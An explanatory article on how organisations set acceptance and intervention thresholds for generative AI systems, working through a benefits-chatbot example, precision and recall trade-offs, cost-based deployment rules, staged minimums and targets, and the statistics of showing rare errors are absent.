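# Setting performance thresholds for generative AI in real use

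## What does it mean to set a performance threshold for generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. A performance threshold is a level of measured performance that someone sets beforehand to decide whether to put such software into use, extend it to more people, or withdraw it. Engineers and drug regulators have long set thresholds. Setting them for generative AI is harder because people make such varied requests of the same product that nobody can list them all in advance.

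Suppose a public agency wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing and disability benefits. Its staff write 500 questions, the chatbot answers them, and experienced caseworkers mark 460 of the answers (92%) correct. Is that good enough to release the chatbot?

What a performance threshold means depends first on whether the agency has tested the model or the AI system. The *model* is the trained program that generates the text. The *AI system* is the whole product that people use: the model, the agency's instructions to it, the benefit rules it looks up, the web page, and any caseworker who checks the answers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. If the benefit rules change in April and nobody updates the documents the system looks up, the system gets worse even though the model has not changed.

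A *metric* expresses performance as a number, in this case the share of answers that caseworkers mark correct. An *acceptance threshold* is the level the system must reach on that metric before the agency may use it, or use it more widely. An *intervention threshold* is the level of performance or harm in live use at which the agency must restrict, repair or withdraw the system. Both thresholds depend on a *comparator*, the alternative against which the agency judges the chatbot, such as its telephone staff or no service at all.

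The last term is the *context of use*, which covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. A caseworker with the rule book open will catch many of the 40 wrong answers. A tenant facing eviction who reads the chatbot's answers on a phone will probably catch few. So 92% might be high enough for the caseworker but far too low for the tenant, even though the model and the questions are the same.

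Researchers have produced far more metrics than thresholds. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems adhere to ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, and found that many lacked guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold. They borrow their vocabulary from system safety engineering, where a *criterion* is the standard for judging whether an observable property is within safe bounds, and a breach of it signals a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. An agency can use a measure without a criterion to rank two chatbots, but not to decide whether to release either.

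### Why a list of test cases is never complete

The agency's 500 questions are the ones its staff thought of. The *use distribution*, the mix of requests and situations the chatbot will face in live use, may be quite different. It will also contain *unanticipated cases*, kinds of request or user that the test's designers did not include, such as a claimant who pastes in a whole tribunal letter or asks about a sister's claim in another country.

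In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman contrast generative AI with an older kind of AI, a program that reads handwritten digits. Someone who wants to use that program in a new country can test it on digits written there. The task is narrow enough to describe, so a good score on the new sample is decent evidence that the program will work there. They see no similar way to describe all the documents that people may ask a language model to summarise. There also isn't always one right answer to score against. A doctor looking for chronic conditions and a doctor worried about drug interactions need different summaries of the same patient's file.

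They conclude that a bad result in tests before release is a reason to doubt the system, but a good result gives no confidence about performance in use. This seems too strong as a general rule. A benefits chatbot that declines everything except questions about two benefits is closer to the digit reader than to an open-ended assistant, and the agency could draw a realistic test sample from its past enquiries. How much a finite sample can establish is a separate, statistical question. Their argument is stronger when the range of permitted uses is wider.

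These systems can also give different answers to the same question, because they choose their words partly at random. One run through the 500 questions therefore records only one of many possible answers to each, and another run might have produced 450 or 468 correct answers instead of 460.

Conversation length also matters, because most tests send a single request and score a single reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of harm that this misses. Compositional harm builds up over many replies that each seem harmless, as when a chatbot agrees a little too readily every time. Other harm is emergent, meaning that the behaviour appears only after several turns. For instance, expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship turn up disproportionately as a conversation goes on. *Open Benchmark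 of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly warns that single-turn tests may not reliably predict behaviour over a whole conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that most test sets assume a "universal" user. Models adjust their replies to who the user appears to be, and one study the paper cites found more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. If the agency's staff wrote all 500 questions in tidy official prose, the 92% describes how the chatbot performs for people who write that way.

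### Output, human interaction and systemic effect

Even if every answer were accurate, the agency would still not know whether claimants understood the answers or how the chatbot affected the benefits service as a whole. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three levels by what they examine. Evaluations at the capability level cover the outputs of the system and its technical parts. Those at the human interaction level cover the people who use the system or see its outputs. Those at the systemic impact level cover the society, economy and natural environment around it.

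In the case of misinformation, for example, evaluators can check the accuracy of a system's output without involving any users. Some methods compare a system's statements with Wikipedia. TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, measures how often a model gives false answers learned from human writing. But accuracy doesn't reliably predict who will be misled. Hardly anyone believes a fake video of a cat scuba diving, but genuine photographs with false captions regularly fool people.

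Testing whether people believe a claim requires experiments with human participants. Researchers ask participants to tell synthetic text from human writing, or measure whether reading synthetic text shifts their views. There is evidence from work on news and social media that labelling some items as false makes people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. Weidinger and colleagues think this effect needs testing in chatbots. If it holds there, putting warnings on doubtful answers could raise trust in wrong answers that carry no warning.

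How a claim spreads depends on institutions. In May 2023 an AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened. The US stock market briefly fell. No test of the image generator could have measured that fall, because it also depended on people sharing the image on a social network and newsrooms not checking it. To study such effects, researchers track public trust in the media or estimate how much of what people read and watch is false.

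The agency's chatbot has the same three levels. The share of correct answers belongs to the output level. Whether a claimant sends the right form before the deadline belongs to the human interaction level. It is an *assisted outcome*, a result that a person reaches with the system's help. If the agency closes its telephone line because it has the chatbot, and people without internet access stop claiming, that is a *systemic effect*, an effect on groups, institutions or society that nobody could see in a single conversation.

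Weidinger and colleagues do not treat the levels as a sequence, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. An agency can measure output before release and human interaction in a trial. However, it can measure systemic effects only once enough people have used the system for long enough, though forecasts and experience with similar technologies may give early hints. Measured systemic effects therefore come too late for the first decision to launch, but they can trigger an intervention threshold or delay a wider release.

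### What makes a metric valid

*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. It has to be settled before the level of a threshold, because a stricter threshold can't make up for an invalid metric. If caseworkers mark an answer correct whenever it contains no false statement, an answer that leaves out the filing deadline counts as correct, and raising the threshold from 92% to 99% doesn't help the claimant who misses the deadline.

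Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, like measuring democracy or media bias. They adapt a four-stage scheme from political science. An evaluator starts with a *background concept*, the loose set of meanings a word carries, and narrows it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The evaluator then uses this definition to build a *measurement instrument*, such as a scoring rule or a set of guidelines for human markers. Applying the instrument produces *measurements*, and the evaluator checks every stage of the process before anyone relies on them.

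The running example is text that demeans social groups. This covers every group and every kind of insult, so the evaluator first chooses specific groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The measurement for each output is the number of times these patterns occur. To build the instrument, the evaluator decides who will count them. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. The evaluator then draws a sample of outputs from a stated population, and the people chosen count the patterns in each one.

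The checking stage can draw on several kinds of evidence. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs. Members of a group might object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an objection Wallach and colleagues encountered in their own industry work. The counts should agree with those from another sound instrument for the same concept, differ from a measure of mere hostility, and help predict related facts outside the test. The evaluator also considers the consequences of measuring, because a filter built on these counts might suppress the words of disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

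Well-known tests have failed checks of this kind. Wallach and colleagues note that scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning vary with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. A test of harmful stereotypes included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". *ImpactBench*, from October 2026, still describes systematic validation of benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, as rare.

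Imperfect tests have worked well enough for comparing models and tracking progress, because a flaw that affects all the models does limited damage. A release decision depends on the absolute score, so the test must measure what it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, but they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. They also insist on new checks whenever an instrument is used in a new context, so a metric that worked for the agency's caseworkers must be checked again for claimants.

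Evaluators need to define the context as carefully as the concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues) extends the scheme so that evaluators define and apply contexts and metrics in the same deliberate way. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues) lists the choices involved in any evaluation: setting, task type, input source, interaction style, duration, metric type and scoring method. Two suppliers could both advertise 92% accuracy after making different choices on all seven.

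### The case for evaluation in context

*Contextual evaluation* means measuring a system in its context of use, or in a close imitation of it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the broadest argument for it in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, where they look at how older industries learned to test their products.

Medical products go through staged testing before approval and monitoring afterwards, because some side effects appear only when many different people take a product. For example, reports to a US database of vaccine adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. This finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

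What is measured in road safety has changed over time. The car industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, which were addressed through lessons, licences and drink-driving laws. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and "crashworthiness", which made manufacturers responsible for the car's design. European rules later extended the idea to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Enforcement mattered too. The US road safety agency tested vehicles regularly, and by the early 1980s its monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres.

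The comparison with medicine is limited because a medicine keeps its composition and has a stated purpose, whereas a developer can alter a chatbot overnight and its users decide what it is for. Weidinger and colleagues accept that open-ended use makes it harder to define what to measure. The practice of correcting earlier tests with evidence from real use carries over best. They give the example of AI-written code that runs properly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Monitoring would reveal this, and the developer could then add a test of whether people can read the code.

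Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, describe 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where strong benchmark results did not lead to practical usefulness. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they span enough fields to show that the problem isn't limited to one profession. For a diagnostic tool, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, would go beyond accuracy and measure patient outcomes, such as the risk of returning to hospital. They would also compare decisions made with and without the tool.

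By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of human interaction and fewer than 10% considered wider context, according to a 2025 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. They attribute the figures to *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 200 evaluations published from January 2018 onwards. The review covered only safety evaluations, so the percentages may not hold for tests of usefulness or quality. The lack of context matters for thresholds because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, evaluators can then measure only what they have already anticipated, and have little basis for deciding what good performance in the real world looks like.

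Two larger counts have appeared since, but neither can be used to update those percentages from 2023, so the current share is unknown. Rismani and colleagues found that 25.4% of the measures they collected concerned the interaction between users and outputs, while 57.3% concerned the model. But their database search stopped at August 2023 and was not limited to generative AI, and 81 of the 201 interaction measures were about users' trust. Reuel and colleagues searched from July to October 2025 and examined 186 reports by developers and 248 sources published after release, but they deliberately excluded effects on people and society that depend on how a system is deployed.

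The term "contextual evaluation" comes from Doshi-Velez and Glassman, who meant something narrower by it. They modelled it on contextual inquiry, a research method that uncovers unanticipated needs. In their version, users evaluate each output as they work on tasks they care about, with an interface that helps them judge it. A study in which volunteers carry out assigned tasks would not qualify. Spelling checkers already work this way, since the program underlines a word and leaves the decision to the writer.

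The writer, however, generally knows how the word should look, whereas a claimant asks the benefits chatbot about a rule because she does not know it. Doshi-Velez and Glassman concede that omissions in an output are harder to notice than errors, and they want designers to help users see them. Where users still cannot judge the output, the agency has to judge it for them before release and choose its own performance threshold.

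## How is an acceptance threshold chosen?

Before an agency sets a minimum score for its chatbot, it makes several decisions that affect what the score means. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on representative data, and setting the threshold itself. The paper is about the EU AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without giving a number, but anyone who sets a threshold faces the same choices. Each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors matter most.

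The example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It sorts images and doesn't generate anything, so the arithmetic is easier to follow.

### Selecting and balancing metrics

A 2025 news report described a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. That figure can be misleading because melanoma is rare. Suppose a clinic tests three detectors on 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas.

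| Detector | Melanomas found (of 20) | Harmless moles flagged (of 9,980) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags a mole | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none |
| Flags sparingly | 10 | 40 | 99.5% | 50% | 20% |
| Flags freely | 18 | 499 | 95.0% | 90% | 3.5% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all moles that the detector classifies correctly. *Recall* is the share of melanomas it finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas. The most accurate detector is useless, and the least accurate one finds the most melanomas.

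Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, although the first can lead to a death and the second leads to an appointment and some worry. The clinic could weight missed melanomas more heavily. The detector that flags freely misses eight fewer melanomas than the one that flags sparingly but raises 459 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one missed melanoma counts for more than about 57 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such weight assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

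Combining the metrics into one score hides this judgement. The widely used F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.29 for the sparing detector and 0.07 for the free one. A clinic that chose by F1 would pick the detector that misses ten cancers, perhaps without realising it had judged how much a missed cancer matters. Another version of the score has an adjustable weight, but doubling the weight doesn't double its effect, so it is hard to set and harder for an outsider to interpret. Reporting recall and precision separately is more transparent, though the clinic must then choose a threshold for each.

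A chatbot needs several metrics too. The UK Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from official guidance. Its engineers used six criteria: groundedness (whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance), relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. Each new version was meant to improve at least one without compromising the others. This rule stops engineers from making answers more complete but less accurate. It doesn't establish that any version is good enough for the public, because it only compares each version with the one before.

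### Measuring on representative data

The test data must resemble the cases the system will be used on. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers often use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same across the training and test data. Doing this for every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis takes a very large dataset, so developers may settle for getting each proportion right separately. A test set can then have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women, and its overall score would be almost no evidence of how well the system works for them.

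The benefits agency has the same problem. Suppose 25 of its 500 questions came from people writing in a second language, and the chatbot answered 15 of those correctly. Accuracy for that group would be 60%, even though overall accuracy was still 92%. The agency therefore needs a minimum accuracy for each group it is worried about, as well as an overall minimum. It also needs more than 25 questions per group, and it should compare the threshold with the lower end of each score's uncertainty range.

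### Choosing a comparator

The last choice is the threshold itself, and the usual starting point is the performance of a person who does the same work. Performance varies between people, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the system should match the average person or the best. A sensible benchmark is the person the user would otherwise have reached. For a tenant who would have phoned the agency, that is an ordinary telephone adviser on an ordinary day. The agency's best caseworker is relevant only if tenants normally get to speak to her.

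The system's role matters as much as the person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if their general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. If the detector replaces the dermatologist's check, they would require it to perform better than dermatologists. If it only supports general practitioners, lower performance may be enough, because the doctor still examines the patient and would otherwise be a non-specialist working without help.

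*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a scheme for companies deciding whether to deploy generative AI, offers a way to estimate this difference. The share of answers that get through with an error is approximately the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the human reviewer misses. If the benefits chatbot is wrong 8% of the time and caseworkers catch 60% of its errors, 3.2% of answers reach claimants with an error. Without the caseworkers, the chatbot would need 96.8% accuracy to do as well.

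The lower threshold is safe only if someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the faults in fluent drafts with citations, but they have not tested this. The approximation may also be too generous, since a system can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers who advise people on food benefits in Los Angeles. Those who saw a wrong chatbot suggestion did worse on the question than those who saw no suggestion.

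A system is sometimes acceptable even though it performs worse than current practice. For example, it might sort patients so that those most likely to have cancer see a dermatologist sooner. Some argue that AI systems should be held to a stricter standard than humans, because people find an AI system's decisions hard to contest and its biases may affect everyone who uses it.

Where there is no current practice, the comparator is no service. A system can still do worse than that. A claimant who gets no answer at midnight may ring the agency in the morning, but one who gets a wrong answer may stop looking and miss the deadline. The comparator can also change after release. If the agency launches the chatbot for use at night and later closes its daytime telephone line, it can no longer justify the threshold by saying that the chatbot is better than nothing.

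An acceptance threshold depends heavily on what the system is compared with, as the release of GOV.UK Chat shows. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the assistant scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants. Assessors marked an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were correct but incomplete. Consumer assistants are a fair comparator for people who would otherwise have used one. But some users said the service had saved them a call to a government department. For them, the comparator is call-centre staff, and the post gives no accuracy figure for those staff. DSIT, the UK government's technology department, describes the tool as a first step that does not replace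 official advice, which makes it easier to defend a lower threshold than an expert adviser would have to meet. The Government Digital Service began a wider release based on its pilots, but neither of its posts states a minimum accuracy that the assistant had to reach.

Some organisations start from what users expect. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, written for the software company's own engineers, tell them to base thresholds on user expectations, and sometimes to wait for feedback after release before setting them. Example thresholds in the guidelines are that at least 85% of explanations should be technically correct and that 95% of responses should arrive within three seconds. This approach works well for speed. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and the Government Digital Service could ask people whether that was too slow. But the approach works badly for accuracy,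 because people often can't tell how accurate a system is. Gosciak and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was. An organisation that waits until after release may also be tempted to accept whatever score it got as good enough.

### When human performance varies or is unknown

A common objection to comparing AI with humans is that nobody knows how well the humans do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one specified a time limit for the people tested, and only one specified their screen resolution. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) similarly found that claims of AI outperforming people on language tests were poorly grounded.

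Even a careful human baseline can mislead when it is used outside the test that produced it. In the control group of Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, 31 caseworkers answered without a chatbot and got 49% of the questions right. This score doesn't show how often caseworkers give wrong advice at work, because the researchers wrote deliberately difficult questions around errors known to occur in the food-benefit programme and asked participants not to use search engines or other tools. Participants also said that only about half the questions reflected everyday situations. The 49% can fairly be compared with a chatbot's score on the same questions, but the benefits agency cannot compare it with the 92% from its own test.

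The agency can reply to the objection by measuring its own staff. It could give the same 500 questions to a dozen telephone advisers, let them use their normal tools, and have the same markers grade all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* recommends publishing individual results so that readers can compare the best and worst performers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how long they had. Developers without a baseline must explain why and justify another reference point, such as expert judgement. The agency can do the same if measuring its staff is impractical.

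Comparing a system with people is still useful when people's performance varies, but the human results should be reported as a range. Poor current practice is a harder problem. If telephone advisers give dangerous advice to one caller in twenty, a chatbot that does the same matches them but leaves claimants no safer. The agency then needs a limit on harm that doesn't depend on how well the advisers perform.

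### The cost rule

One way to find such a limit is to put a value on each result. Let *b* be the value of a correct answer, and suppose there are several kinds of error, each with its own probability *p* and cost *c*. Over many requests, the average benefit per request is the share of correct answers times *b*. The average harm is the sum, over all the kinds of error, of *p* × *c*. Compared with offering no service, and leaving running costs aside, the agency should deploy the system when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

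(share correct) × *b* > *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

If there is only one kind of error, accuracy must exceed *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the benefit of a correct answer and *c* is the harm of a wrong one. For example, the system needs more than 90% accuracy if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and more than 99% if it does 99 times as much.

Suppose the agency values a correct answer at £10, mostly in time saved. Of the 40 wrong answers in its test, 35 (7% of all answers) would waste a claimant's time, at a cost of £20 each. The other five (1%) would each cause a missed deadline, which the agency prices at £600 in lost benefit. The expected gain is 0.92 × £10 = £9.20 per question, and the expected harm is 0.07 × £20 + 0.01 × £600 = £7.40. The chatbot passes because the expected gain exceeds the expected harm by £1.80 per question.

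A housing charity might object that a missed deadline can lead to eviction and should count as £2,000. The table shows how the result changes.

| Cost of a missed deadline | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 (agency) | £9.20 | £7.40 | +£1.80 |
| £780 (break-even) | £9.20 | £9.20 | £0 |
| £2,000 (charity) | £9.20 | £21.40 | −£12.20 |

The agency and the charity need to agree only on whether a missed deadline costs more or less than £780, not on its exact cost. If they accept the charity's figure and the other figures stay the same, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.39%, or just under two in 500 answers, and serious errors must stay below it.

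Whether the chatbot is acceptable also depends on what it is compared with. If the telephone line is worth £3 per call after paying its staff, the chatbot is better than no service by the agency's own figures but worse than the telephone line. It could therefore be worth adding at night, if the line is closed then, but a bad replacement for the line during the day.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives a fuller version for choosing between language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. For each request, it adds up the running cost, the cost of delay, the price of an error times its probability, and the price of declining to answer times its probability. The price of declining is important for a benefits chatbot, which could avoid most errors by refusing most questions. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) also counts the cost of checking outputs and reworking the faulty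 ones, which can use up much of the time a company hoped to save.

The weak point is the price of an error. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for a medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They take an average payout of about $500,000 and assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of them arising from a real error, and one diagnostic error per 100 diagnoses. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, which gives a price of $333 per error. (The same passage also rounds the estimate to about $1,000.)

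This figure is what an error costs the hospital, and it leaves out nearly all of the patient's losses. It assigns no cost to the other 1,499 errors, including any that kill someone whose family never sues. Zellinger and Thomson explicitly define the price of an error as what the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid it. That definition would be perverse for a benefits agency, because an error that makes a claimant miss a deadline may save the agency money. A public body has to count the claimant's losses as well.

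When costs are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson suggest repeating the calculation with different prices, since the best choice of model often stays the same over a wide range. They also suggest treating the price as a random quantity and averaging over its possible values. Averaging makes sense when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as the size of future malpractice payouts, but less so when people disagree about how bad an eviction is, since neither side may accept the average.

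### Separate minimums for critical metrics

Because the cost rule adds everything together, small benefits to many people, such as time saved on the phone, can outweigh disasters for a few others, such as losing their homes. If the agency valued a correct answer at £25 instead of £10, the expected benefit would rise to £23. The chatbot would then pass even at the charity's price of £2,000 per missed deadline, although it would still cause five missed deadlines in every 500 questions.

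For this reason, a critical metric, meaning one where failure can cause serious harm, needs its own minimum that no other score can offset. Ali and colleagues accept trading one metric against another when a bank ranks models, but not when it decides whether to rely on a system. The agency can apply the minimums first, then use the cost rule to choose among the systems that pass.

Setting too many minimums can also exclude good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their rule rejects more systems as the number of tests grows, and advise setting minimums only for metrics tied to a material harm.

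EnterpriseVal has two thresholds for every such metric. The lower one, which Ali and colleagues call the outer threshold, is the minimum for any use. The business should base it on the harm a failure would do and the safeguards already in place. The inner threshold is the target at which the system can expand without extra controls. The company rejects a system that misses any minimum and may expand one that meets every target. Any other system falls into a conditional zone, where the company may use it with closer review, spot checks or a narrower range of tasks, and must commit to a date for reaching the target. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on both thresholds before they see the results.

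The conditional zone between the minimum and the target lets the agency match its response to the size of the shortfall. If the minimum were 85% and the target 95%, its chatbot, at 92%, could draft answers for caseworkers to check while engineers improved it. Under a single pass mark of 90%, the agency would treat a score of 89.9% the same as one of 40%.

Ali and colleagues tried the scheme at a global bank. Two models, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, drafted sections of loan memos, and human graders scored the drafts.

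| Metric | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that the text really uses | over 65% | over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Required elements included | over 50% | over 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Unsupported statements | under 10% | under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Mandatory policy items caught | over 75% | over 80% | 80% | 95% |

Llama 4 met every target. Gemini 2.5 made half as many unsupported statements as Llama 4 but fell in the conditional zone, because it scored 80% on policy items and the target was more than 80%. The bank kept no record of sample sizes, so nobody can tell whether this difference was real, and Ali and colleagues say the bank should have graded more items. They also found that the bank had reversed the thresholds for irrelevant text, making the target looser than the minimum. Some of the other thresholds look lax. For example, a memo that left out 40%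 of its required elements would have met the relevant target.

The pilot also showed that changing the weights in a combined score can change which model scores higher. With equal weights, Llama 4 led Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45. When Ali and colleagues gave more weight to citations and unsupported statements, Gemini 2.5 led by 2.62 to 2.37.

### A practitioner's bar and its results

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested how much a stricter set of minimums changes the outcome. It covered six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking whether an account balance adds up. Each task was run with four models in three set-ups, making 72 combinations, and each combination was run three times.

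Ahuja judged each combination against two bars. The demonstration bar required one fully correct run on one case, which is roughly what a committee sees when a supplier shows off a product. The production bar had four parts:

- at least 99% of the individual items correct across every case and every run
- identical output when given the same input again
- at least 95% of quoted passages present in the source document
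- stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration bar, 22 had accuracy problems and three failed solely because their output changed from run to run, which a single demonstration cannot reveal. One model scored 92.7% across all the tasks but 31.9% on checking account balances, so the average would have hidden a serious failure.

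Ahuja also estimated how much of the output a person would still have to check to keep remaining errors to 1%. With a plain set-up, the person would have to check all of it, because nothing indicated where the errors might be. When the model had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%. A second pass in which the model checked its own work lowered it to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. The second-pass set-up held the error limit in 16 of 20 cases, and the set-up with citations and confidence held it in 17. Ahuja describes the second-pass set-up as the only one that failed to hold the limit, but these counts are too close to support so sharp a contrast.

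Ahuja describes the bars as one practitioner's view, not a standard. The sample is modest, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents that were cleaner than real ones. No combination passed the production bar on the two tasks with real company filings. During the study, Ahuja also found that an error in the answer key had caused two models to be marked wrong for giving the right answer. A few such errors can determine whether a combination passes a 99% bar.

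Ahuja's 99%, GOV.UK Chat's 90% and GitLab's 85% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Ahuja counted single items such as a fee or a date, the Government Digital Service counted whole answers, and GitLab's example refers to explanations of a technical subject. An answer made of ten independent items, each 99% likely to be right, has only about a 90% chance of being completely right.

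### Who should decide

All three parties who set thresholds under EnterpriseVal work for the company. They know the business and its regulators, but none of them is harmed when a customer gets a bad decision. In the benefits example, the decision to release the chatbot depended on the choice between £600 and £2,000. Claimants know more than the agency's engineers about how a missed deadline affects a household.

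*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which every stakeholder, including the people affected, has a minimum standard and can reject any proposal that falls below it. Stakeholders only answer yes or no, without having to explain their standards or put a price on anything. Choo and colleagues conclude that if no available option satisfies everyone, the designers should change the options. The agency could, for instance, have the chatbot pass every question about deadlines to a person.

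The model also allows mixtures, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful system and 10% to a safer one. A mixture can satisfy everyone on average even when no single option does. Mixtures are less attractive for a benefits service, because each claimant gets only one of the systems, and some would get the worse one by chance. Giving everyone a veto also lets one party set an impossible standard and block a system that would help many people. An agency could reasonably give claimants a veto over the limit on serious errors but only consult them on matters like speed and tone.

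Asking the people affected is possible, but reaching the right ones takes effort. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports interviews with ten people about a chatbot for US food benefits. All ten had dealt with the programme in the previous two years and had been rejected at least once. The researchers recruited them through an online forum, and nine had a bachelor's or professional degree. The sample probably left out people who struggle with websites, who may depend most on the telephone line.

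People can't take part in the decision if they don't know about the system. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by a British campaign organisation in October 2026, found that the Home Office does not tell asylum claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases. Claimants therefore can't question how many errors the Home Office is willing to accept. The benefits agency could avoid this by publishing its error limits, and the costs it used to set them, before release, when the housing charity can still argue that £600 is too low.

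## How much can testing show about cases nobody anticipated?

Suppose the benefits agency tests its chatbot on *n* questions and finds no serious errors, meaning errors that would make a claimant miss a deadline. The true rate of serious errors, *p*, could still be above zero. Each question has a 1 − *p* chance of producing no serious error, so the chance that *n* independent questions all produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

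A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 100 questions in a test 37% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the rate is lower. With 299 questions, the chance of a perfect score drops to just under 5%, so if the chatbot passes them all, the agency can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

The highest rate that a clean test leaves open is about 3/*n*. This approximation comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to reports on keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the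 true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

| Rate of serious errors to rule out | Clean questions needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.39% | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The table's 0.39% limit on serious errors comes from the cost rule, with a missed deadline priced at £2,000 by the housing charity. The agency's 500 questions are too few to show that the chatbot meets this limit, because even if it made no serious errors on them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

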